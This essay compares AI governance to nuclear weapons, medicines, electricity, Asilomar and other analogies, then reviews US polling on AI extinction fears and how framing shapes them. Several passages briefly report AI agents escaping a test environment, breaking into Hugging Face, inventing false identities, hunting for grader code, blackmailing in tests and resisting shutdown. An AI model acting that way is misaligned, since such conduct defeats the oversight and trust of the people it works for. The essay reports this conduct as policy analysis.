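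Her other comparison is about "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard their weapons and build in protection against unauthorised use, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Gibbons argues that if advanced models threaten humanity's existence, companies should guard them as strictly as nuclear weapons, although she doubts this is possible. She wants more secure test environments in the near term, and thinks safety may also require delayed releases and strict limits on AI that improves itself.

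A company can copy much of the military's approach to custody by keeping a model's weights locked up and selling only the answers. It can't copy the approach to use, because a bomb deters attack while it sits in a bunker, but a model is worth nothing until people can use it. Nuclear surety is a good guide to preventing theft, but it offers little protection against a customer with bad intentions.

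Military custody can fail too. In August 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. The warheads could not exploit that mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents, as Gibbons notes, found a weakness in their test environment and used it to get out.

### Surprise and independent action

Nuclear strategy assumes that people decide whether to use the weapons. Deterrence works by threatening leaders' cities, armies and lives. Such threats may discourage a government from building a dangerous AI system, but there is no reason to expect them to restrain a system that is already out of control. Nuclear history is therefore of little use for understanding loss of control over AI.

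The closest nuclear cases involve machines that misinformed people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. This resembles the danger Wiener described, in which people have too little time to correct a fast machine. But people still had to decide how to respond to the Soviet warning, whereas an AI agent may act without a human decision.

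Bombs are also easier to predict than AI models. Castle Bravo was far more powerful than its designers had predicted, but they did expect an explosion. An AI developer can be surprised by what a model does as well as by how capable it is. For example, a developer who only wants to know how well AI agents can hack may find them inventing false identities or looking for the grader's code.

This makes it hard to borrow rules from nuclear power. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends "affirmative safety", a principle of modern nuclear regulation under which the operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit. A reactor engineer can estimate how often a pump will fail and what would happen next, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how often a new model will deceive people. Regulators could still require developers to present evidence before a release,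 though any precise probability they gave would be a guess.

Unlike the bomb, AI is unpredictable and can act by itself. These differences may be reasons to reject the nuclear comparison, but they are also reasons for concern.

### Hiroshima and the luck of the nuclear age

In a September 2026 Foreign Affairs analysis, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval translated into Russian, two experts accept that AI resembles nuclear technology in its power, its mix of good and bad uses and the rivalry it causes. But they argue that nuclear controls can inspire rules for AI, not serve as a template for them. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the same analysis, emphasises that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models,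 whereas inspectors can track nuclear materials.

The experts also think AI has had no event like the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which turned fear of a new technology into political action. They think the recent incidents with AI agents were too remote from most people's lives to create the lasting pressure that a system of oversight needs. They don't recommend waiting for a catastrophe to create that pressure.

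This is a plausible account of why the public is not demanding controls, but Hiroshima did less to bring about controls than the account implies. The Baruch Plan failed soon afterwards, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 25 years after the bombings. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If they are right, a disaster would lead to an agreement on AI only if the United States and China also believed that they shared the danger.

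The experts' strongest argument is that people give nuclear controls too much credit. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today there are nine, which looks like a triumph for treaties and inspectors. But the reasons that countries stopped were mixed:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with promises of protection.
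- Libya yielded to long pressure from the United States and Britain.
- Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies.
- South Africa dismantled its six warheads as apartheid was ending.

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and got it. The analysis also credits Israeli air strikes with destroying the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, which oversimplifies the Iraqi case. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued the bomb in secret until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed.

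Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* similarly concludes that few states have nuclear weapons because the vast majority weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against building them. Rules and pressure could make the bomb harder to build, but a country willing to accept the drawbacks would probably succeed in time.

This is a serious obstacle to repeating the success with AI. Sweden could do without a bomb, which would not have treated its patients or helped its companies. Few governments will think they can do without AI. Some might accept buying access from abroad, as many countries buy reactor fuel, but they would have to trust the supplier not to cut them off. The nuclear record is therefore weak evidence of whether states would give up something that nearly all of them want.

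The two experts also take little reassurance from the 81 years without a nuclear war, because disaster came so close. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 81 years, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 44% (0.99^81). A long peace is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find unacceptable, and it is poor evidence that nuclear safeguards were good enough or that safeguards modelled on them would be.

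In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode from October, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governments should work out how to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. Although the episode is about the analogy's limits, they draw on nuclear history here, saying that the same was true of nuclear weapons.

### Does the analogy need close similarity?

Hatz defends the comparison, though she accepts most of the differences that critics list. She finds that scholars use nuclear history in at least three ways that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. They borrow its concepts to describe rivalry, treat its failed policies as warnings, and cite it to make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

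Her evidence is good on how scholars use the analogy, but weaker on whether it helps. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so almost everyone in the sample already thought the comparison was worthwhile. Some of them also acknowledge that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can test what would have happened under different policies.

Concepts borrowed from the nuclear debate work when they describe something the two cases share. The Prisoner's Dilemma is about mistrust, so it applies to AI companies as well as it does to superpowers. A concept that depends on a fact about weapons is harder to transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states don't try to build superintelligence because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. The borrowed term makes this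 arrangement seem better understood than it is. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because each side could count many of the other's missiles and knew that enough of its own would survive an attack to retaliate. A government may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, so it may sabotage too early or too late.

Warnings from nuclear history can be very useful. Hatz cites Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because even with equally strict secrecy, their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. This is persuasive because spying and competition work in much the same way whether the secret is a bomb design or an algorithm. The argument therefore does depend on a similarity,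 but between the people involved rather than the technologies.

Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This stretches the defence of the analogy too far, because if the analogy is useful both when the cases match and when they don't, no result could count against it. People can also learn that software is hard to inspect by studying it directly, without mentioning the IAEA. The comparison helps here only if somebody was about to copy the nuclear policy, although that is often the case.

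The last use of the comparison requires the least similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan failed, but it shows that a shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for AI partly on this basis. However, an idea can get a hearing without being a good one. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China also drew on the 1940s, recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race for advanced AI.

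## What else is AI compared to, and what does each comparison imply?

The bomb is only one of many things that people compare AI to. In 2023 the researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them into five groups, according to what they describe:

- what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick)
- how it works (an agent, an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids")
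- how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave)
- what people can do with it (get advice, fight a war, run an economy on it as they do on electricity)
- what side effects it has (pollution, legal confusion, catastrophe).

Maas describes five points at which a comparison can affect what governments and courts do. It can influence what engineers build. In the early 1950s, ideologists in the Soviet Union attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Soviet scientists came to see computers as aids to human thought rather than thinking machines. A comparison can also determine which academics study a technology and whether politicians notice it. It can also suggest a remedy. Officials who call AI a "product" will turn to product safety law, which doesn't cover dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system.

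Finally, the choice of comparison can decide a lawsuit. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a judge likens a chatbot to a search engine, the chatbot's owner may get some of that protection. If the judge treats the chatbot as the author of its answers, the owner may have to pay damages for its false statements.

Maas thinks an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too generous when someone uses an analogy to make a prediction, because predictions can fail. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) is stricter. It favors metaphors as aids to intuition but cautions against trusting any article that says AI will certainly cause something because it is just like something else.

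### Electricity

Andrew Ng popularized the slogan that AI is the new electricity. Executives like the comparison because almost every industry came to use electricity. People who see AI as a normal technology like it because electrification took decades. A government that takes the comparison seriously will build infrastructure, train workers and try to stop a few suppliers from overcharging everyone else.

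Electricity also killed people and burned down buildings. American insurers and engineers responded in the 1890s with a national wiring code and laboratories that tested appliances. These rules covered wiring and appliances rather than the current itself, so the comparison supports regulating particular uses of AI rather than the underlying models. That approach worked for electricity because current is much the same everywhere and does nothing until somebody connects it to a machine. AI differs because a new model may do things the last one couldn't, and an AI agent can connect itself to some tools without a person doing it.

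*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology and with two milder precedents, the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computing from personal computers to the internet and mobile phones. The nuclear comparison supports independent audits, incident reporting and export controls. The industrial comparison supports retraining, insurance against lost wages and competition policy. The computing comparison is mainly a guide to what to expect, namely that a few companies will dominate production while use spreads widely, and that people will lose some privacy.

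Makrehchi thinks all three are true at once. Governments can pursue some of the resulting policies together, such as retraining clerks and auditing laboratories, but others conflict. For example, he wants open standards and wide access to computing power, but also controls on sensitive capabilities. A developer who publishes a model's weights may promote openness but defeat those controls. He also suggests watching whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than overseers can reduce it. These tests are more useful than his lenses because people can apply them without first deciding what AI resembles.

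### Medicines and aircraft

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The FDA approves medicines in the United States. According to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*, his remark followed Anthropic's decision to give only selected companies its Claude Mythos Preview model, which could find and potentially exploit software flaws. The remark was striking because the administration's vice president had mocked hand-wringing about safety.

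People who compare AI to medicine mostly want developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. Congress imposed that requirement on drug makers in 1938, a year after an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test the medicine for safety. LeCun's comparison with airliners implies a similar policy, plus investigators who publish what went wrong after each crash.

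A drug trial works because the pill has a fixed composition and a stated use, and acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. A general AI model has thousands of uses, its users can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Approval before sale would also have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during testing. Aircraft are a better comparison for the risks of testing. A prototype can crash into a town, so regulators restrict where test pilots may fly.

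Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that AI systems produce speech, so drug-style approval would look like prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published, which American courts almost never allow. This is a serious objection to licensing a program that writes essays, but a much weaker one for an agent that breaks into servers. The article also rightly questions the phrase "proven safe", though the FDA doesn't hold medicines to that standard either. It approves chemotherapy drugs that make patients very ill because untreated cancer is worse.

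The policy that followed was much milder than Hassett's comparison implied. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes approval before release, reports that the president's June order set up a voluntary evaluation and stated that it should not be read as a licensing regime. Part of the reason may be that the executive branch has no clear authority to make such tests compulsory, as Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and his interviewer discussed for Lawfare in May.

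### Engineered germs and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other prominent scientists asked their field to pause certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the work.

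They matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Some experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria so weakened that they would die outside. They ruled out a few experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed the rules as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

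Supporters of a pause in AI cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can stop, think and carry on. The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI there in 2017, and in 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Comparing AI to germs has one clear advantage over comparing it to medicines, because it favours containment during the research itself. It also fits Joy's worry about things that copy themselves.

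But the scientists at Asilomar faced an easier task than AI developers do. Most worked at universities on public grants, so the agency that funded them could enforce the rules, and hardly anyone had a fortune at stake yet. AI developers also have no well-tested equivalent of a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory. And the scientists left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting offers little guidance on deliberate misuse.

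Sceptics can point out that the fears of 1975 turned out to be mostly groundless. Defenders of the pause usually reply that it was short and the rules loosened as evidence came in, so the caution did little harm. I think that is right about 1975, but it applies to AI only if developers can get the evidence without taking the risk.

### A tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton compares humanity to the owner of "this really cute tiger cub". In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says the owner should worry unless he can be very sure that the cub won't want to kill him when it grows up. By July 2025, after Anthropic had published its blackmail tests, Hinton had extended the comparison: "It's a tiger cub that can already blackmail you" (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025).

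Hinton's tiger comparison relies on the same argument as Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it has a task to finish. Hinton himself says the tiger is a way to understand the situation "emotionally".

Comparing AI to a tiger cub also assumes that we know what it will become. People know what cubs turn into because they have seen adult tigers, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. An AI model also doesn't grow up by itself, since developers build its successor and could decide not to. A more hopeful person might compare AI to a puppy, because people turned wolves into dogs by breeding from the animals that behaved well. Developers select for good behaviour too, although they may end up with systems that are merely good at seeming tame.

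Taken literally, the comparison means people should get rid of the cub, but Hinton asks for less. He wants companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety research, and governments to set up international institutes that study how to make AI benevolent. Zhao (2025) reports that by December he was hoping for AI with "maternal instincts", which would not choose to stop caring about people, just as most mothers would not choose to stop caring about their children. People own the animal in his first comparison and are the baby in his second, so he seems to have become less hopeful about keeping control. The second comparison describes a good outcome but doesn't explain how to train a system to produce it.

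Other people compare AI to animals to ask different questions. The questions Maas lists include whether AI might deserve protection from cruelty and who is responsible when it does damage. If a dog bites someone, its owner often has to pay, and a legislator could apply that rule to AI agents without settling whether they will ever become deadly.

### Frankenstein and the genie

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, is horrified by it and runs away. The creature turns to murder after everyone it meets has rejected it. Headline writers use "Frankenstein" for any invention that turns on its maker. People who think such fears are silly use the name too, following the novelist Isaac Asimov, who called the fear of robots a "Frankenstein complex". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rise against humanity. *Artificial Intelligence*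 (Bender, 2026) identifies the play as the source of the word "robot".

The popular version of the Frankenstein story implies that researchers should give up the work. The novel supports a duty of care at least as strongly, since Frankenstein's worst failure is arguably abandoning what he made. A modern lawmaker might conclude that developers should monitor their systems after release and pay for any harm the systems cause. On either reading, the story is a poor guide to an industry because it has one guilty inventor and no investors, rivals or regulators.

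People use the genie to make two points. One is that a wish can come true in a way nobody wanted, which is what Schneier meant by "genie behavior" and is close to Wiener's warning about purposes. This point favours careful instructions and a way to interrupt the system. The other is that nobody can put a genie back in its bottle. Some people conclude that developers should be very careful about what they release, and others conclude that control is already pointless. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, though, the fisherman does get the genie back in, by pretending not to believe that it ever fitted.

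The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think stories have damaged the debate. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they trace the damage to science fiction of the 1990s, in which superhuman machines either eliminate people or serve them. They are right that vivid stories can draw attention away from duller possibilities. But Good described an intelligence explosion decades before the 1990s, and an idea's appearance in fiction is not evidence against it. Szilard, for example, had read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel before he thought of the chain reaction.

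### A library or a market

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to comparing AI to a human mind, a comparison so common that people hardly notice it. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, summarised in NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*, she argues that people who assume AI thinks like a human become more willing to give it human responsibilities, such as counselling, and to take its exam results at face value.

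Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. Researchers who think of a model as an individual mind naturally give it IQ tests. But the designers of human tests assumed that nobody taking them had memorised large parts of the internet, so a score that predicts a person's other abilities may not predict a model's. Comparing a model to a person also affects the law. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted books by asking whether he breaks the law when he learns from a textbook. Mitchell replies that nobody could make this case for a library. She also thinks people who see AI as a tool will regulate it like a medical device or a car, while people who see it as an agent that might go rogue will want tougher measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training.

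Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans compare AI to a library in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that a large model is a way for people to use what other people have written. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

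They also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, which compress more information than any person could handle. A price sums up the costs of many producers the buyer will never meet. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with disastrous results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where problems were growing. Language models have a similar weakness, in that they tend to be less accurate about rare situations than common ones.

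This view is popular with social scientists, and it implies a need for institutions like those that tamed earlier technologies. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators. Farrell and colleagues stress that all of these took a long effort to establish. They also want people to examine who profits, since the owners of a model gain from cheap access to other people's writing.

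The comparison with a library leaves out action. Farrell and colleagues accepted in 2025 that future systems might be more like intelligent agents, but said that large language models were no more agents than card catalogues were. Sixteen months later, agents built on such models broke into Hugging Face. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that the models were recombining human tactics and that other software turned their text into action. That may explain how the break-in happened, but a security team had to stop these agents, which is never true of a card catalogue. The comparison with a market fits better here, because markets have no intentions either and can still ruin people who never traded in them.

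### One decision, three comparisons

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at biology and finding software flaws, and wants to publish the weights.

Someone who compares AI to the bomb will say that a company should keep its model's weights secret and sell access to the model on its own computers. Governments don't hand out plutonium and ask people to use it responsibly, they would argue, and the company could never recall the weights after releasing them.

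Someone who compares AI to medicine will say that a company should publish a model's weights only if independent testers have examined the model and the benefits outweigh the risks. But a regulator can withdraw a drug if side effects appear after approval, whereas nobody can withdraw published weights, so the testers would need more confidence than the FDA does. They would also have to test what a hostile user could make the model do by removing its restrictions or retraining it.

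Someone who compares AI to a library will favor making a model public unless there is a specific reason not to. The model condenses what millions of people wrote, and secrecy would leave a few companies in control of it. Libraries restrict access to some material while staying open, and a company could similarly leave the most dangerous research out of the training data.

The three answers rest on different guesses about the model, and most of those guesses can be checked:

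| Question about the model | Answer that favours withholding | Answer that favours publishing |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it help novices? | Far more than a search engine and existing open models | Hardly at all |
| What is the worst likely use? | An epidemic | More convincing spam |
| Can defenders prepare? | No, or only over many years | Yes, within weeks |
| Can users restore dangerous abilities? | Cheaply | Only with great expertise and expense |
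| What does it take to run? | A laptop | A large data centre |
| Is anything similar already public? | No | Yes |

The first question matters most for the biology. Testers could give 100 novices a harmless laboratory task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, and let half of them use the model as well as the internet. If five people succeed without the model and six with it, the library is the better guide. If five succeed without it and 30 with it, the bomb is. (These numbers are invented.)

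For the software flaws, the third question matters more. Maas notes that publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders, because the software's maker can fix it, but that weaknesses in society can be much harder to fix. The company could give software makers the model some months before anyone else, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and decide about the weights after they have fixed the flaws. A head start of some months would not protect people against a new virus if a vaccine took years to reach them.

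The answer to the last question can change while the company is still testing. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, keeping the weights secret will protect almost nobody.

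## Does the way AI danger is described change what the public thinks?

People who compare AI to a bomb, a medicine or a library usually hope to change somebody's mind. Researchers have three ways to find out whether this works. They can poll people and see how far the answers depend on the question. They can classify large numbers of news articles to learn what the public has been reading. Or they can run an experiment, giving different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. The experiment is the best way to show that a description caused a change of opinion. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

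### How many Americans fear extinction?

Polls from August 2025 to October 2026 put the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity anywhere from 16% to 73%. The lowest figure comes from YouGov, which questioned 1,128 citizens in August 2025. The highest is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after a summer of news about rogue agents. The other three polls fall in between. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before that summer. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one that ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos released in October.

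| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned (38% very) |
| Politico, September 2026 | How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% moderate or worse (37% significant or almost certain) |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | How high is the risk of human extinction? | 33% high |
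| The Argument, May and June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which causes of extinction are most likely? (Pick up to three) | 16% chose AI |

The results of the three autumn polls are much more alike than their headlines. The share giving a strong answer was 38%, 37% and 33%. So roughly a third of Americans regard the danger as serious, and another quarter to a third regard it as moderate. Journalists can report either that most Americans fear extinction or that most do not, depending on whether they count the moderate group.

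AI's 16% is so low because people could pick only three causes, and 55% of them picked nuclear war. In April 2023, YouGov had instead asked 1,000 citizens about each cause separately, and found that 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI doing so. With both methods, the public ranked AI well below nuclear weapons, although the Statement on AI Risk mentions the two dangers in the same sentence.

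The 2023 poll also showed that naming a cause makes people worry more. Before mentioning any particular danger, YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned, though anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons must logically fear extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it. Some of the concern about AI probably has the same cause.

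Fear of extinction also seems to have little effect on people's political priorities. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but did not put it in their top two. Some may have been thinking of the distant future. In 2023, 51% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to die out within a thousand years, but only 18% within ten. Others may have agreed with a dramatic statement when doing so had no consequences for them.

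People are more worried about less exotic harms. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. The public is closer to Franzen, who worries about misuse, than to Scher, who worries about takeover.

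### Slow down, pause or ban

Americans give much the same answer about the speed of AI however pollsters put the question. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% said "too fast" in an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, got 63% from 5,119 adults in February, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for a May poll by the Economist and YouGov. Gottfried and colleagues offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and only 19% said the pace was about right. In the Associated Press poll, where nearly everybody chose a speed, 27% said it was about right. When undecided people have to choose, they seem to move towards "about right", while the share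 saying "too fast" stays about the same.

Opinion about what to do is much less stable. When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing AI development and carrying on, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to carry on. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on would apparently prefer something milder.

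*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. One proposal was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban therefore depended on the alternative offered, so its supporters and opponents can each cite an accurate figure that favors their side.

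The institute campaigns for AI regulation and chose the questions. Three of them were statements for people to agree or disagree with, a format that inflates support because some people agree with almost anything. On one question, 86% said the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but they were not told how it would work or what it would cost. Even so, a majority supported oversight in all eight versions of the question about federal policy, with support between 59% and 78%. The wording affects the size of that majority but does not seem to affect whether there is one.

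Smaller changes of wording may matter less than people suspect. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause:

- A bare question found 57% in favour.
- A version that mentioned the open letter and its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" found 61%.
- A version that added the critics' case found 60%.

With about 333 people per version, this experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points, so it could easily have missed a real effect of 5 points. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked a much larger sample the second version, word for word, and 69% had supported the pause. The two results for the same question differ by 8 points, twice the largest difference between wordings in the experiment. The earlier poll was taken closer to the letter's publication and asked different questions beforehand, and either may explain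 the gap.

Campaigners' polls also tend to attach a reason to the pause. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". That wording could lead people to imagine that somebody will prove it, perhaps soon. People might well answer differently if asked about a pause with no foreseeable end.

### Has concern grown?

Long-running polls on AI are rare, as Our World in Data points out, and a rise between two differently worded questions tells us nothing. The best series is from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that recruits its respondents at random. Since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these figures for people who were more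 concerned:

| Year | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% |

Almost the whole rise came between December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and August 2023. Since then only the young have become more worried. Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire shows that the 2021 question, unlike the current one, began by explaining what AI programs do. This can't account for the rise, since the 2022 survey already used the current wording and its result was only a point higher than in 2021.

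ChatGPT, the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's resignation and the Statement on AI Risk all came in those months, so the poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product. Someone who had just watched a computer write a decent essay in ten seconds could have become uneasy without hearing any of the warnings.

Fear of extinction has followed a different path, dipping and then recovering without steady growth. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) shows 43% that November. The share was 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov (2025) reports a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. With samples of about 1,100, chance often produces changes almost as large as 6 points. Gallup's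 *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern on the broader question of whether AI does more harm than good, with 40% saying it does in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

Public opinion of AI has so far changed little after the alarming news of summer 2026. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the usual margin of error. Yet 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. These questions are about AI in general, though, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers.

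Polls differ on whether older people worry more about AI than younger people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern outweighed excitement for 73% of voters aged 65 and over but only 41% of those under 35. In the same month, Pew found almost no difference between its youngest and oldest groups. The results may differ partly because the AI Policy Institute used an opt-in panel, made up of people who volunteer for online surveys. Pew warned in 2024 that such panels are especially unreliable for young adults. In Russia, older people are also more worried. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a November survey of 1,800 adults in which 59% considered fears of losing control of AI justified, including 49% of people under 30 and 68% of those over 60.

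### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports Pew's surveys of 5,410 members of the public and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts through the programmes of AI conferences. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. But more than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

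Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a newer, much smaller survey, in which the website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Nearly 40% thought companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. In AI Impacts' larger survey, equal shares preferred faster and slower progress. So researchers are more hopeful than the public and less keen on slowing down, though many take the risk of catastrophe seriously.

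Polls of ordinary people don't fit well with the explanation that experts fear AI less because they know more about it. In 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Age complicates this comparison, because young people use AI more, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to have this fear. At the end of 2024, the figure was 49% among people who claimed to know a great deal about AI. Another explanation is that experts have built careers on AI and expect to gain from it. Gottfried and colleagues found that even ordinary Americans are less gloomy about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society, with 31% expecting it to harm them personally and 40% expecting it to harm society.

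### What the news coverage contained

People who are not experts learn about AI partly from the news, and before ChatGPT that news was mostly positive. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of *New York Times* coverage of AI and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control had grown in the later years. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho studied five large American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that journalists mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically.

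The most direct comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund. They analysed 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. They classified sentences by the situation described, so "AI threatens jobs" and "AI endangers workers" count as the same kind of statement. After the launch, coverage increased tenfold, relied more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely to danger and risk.

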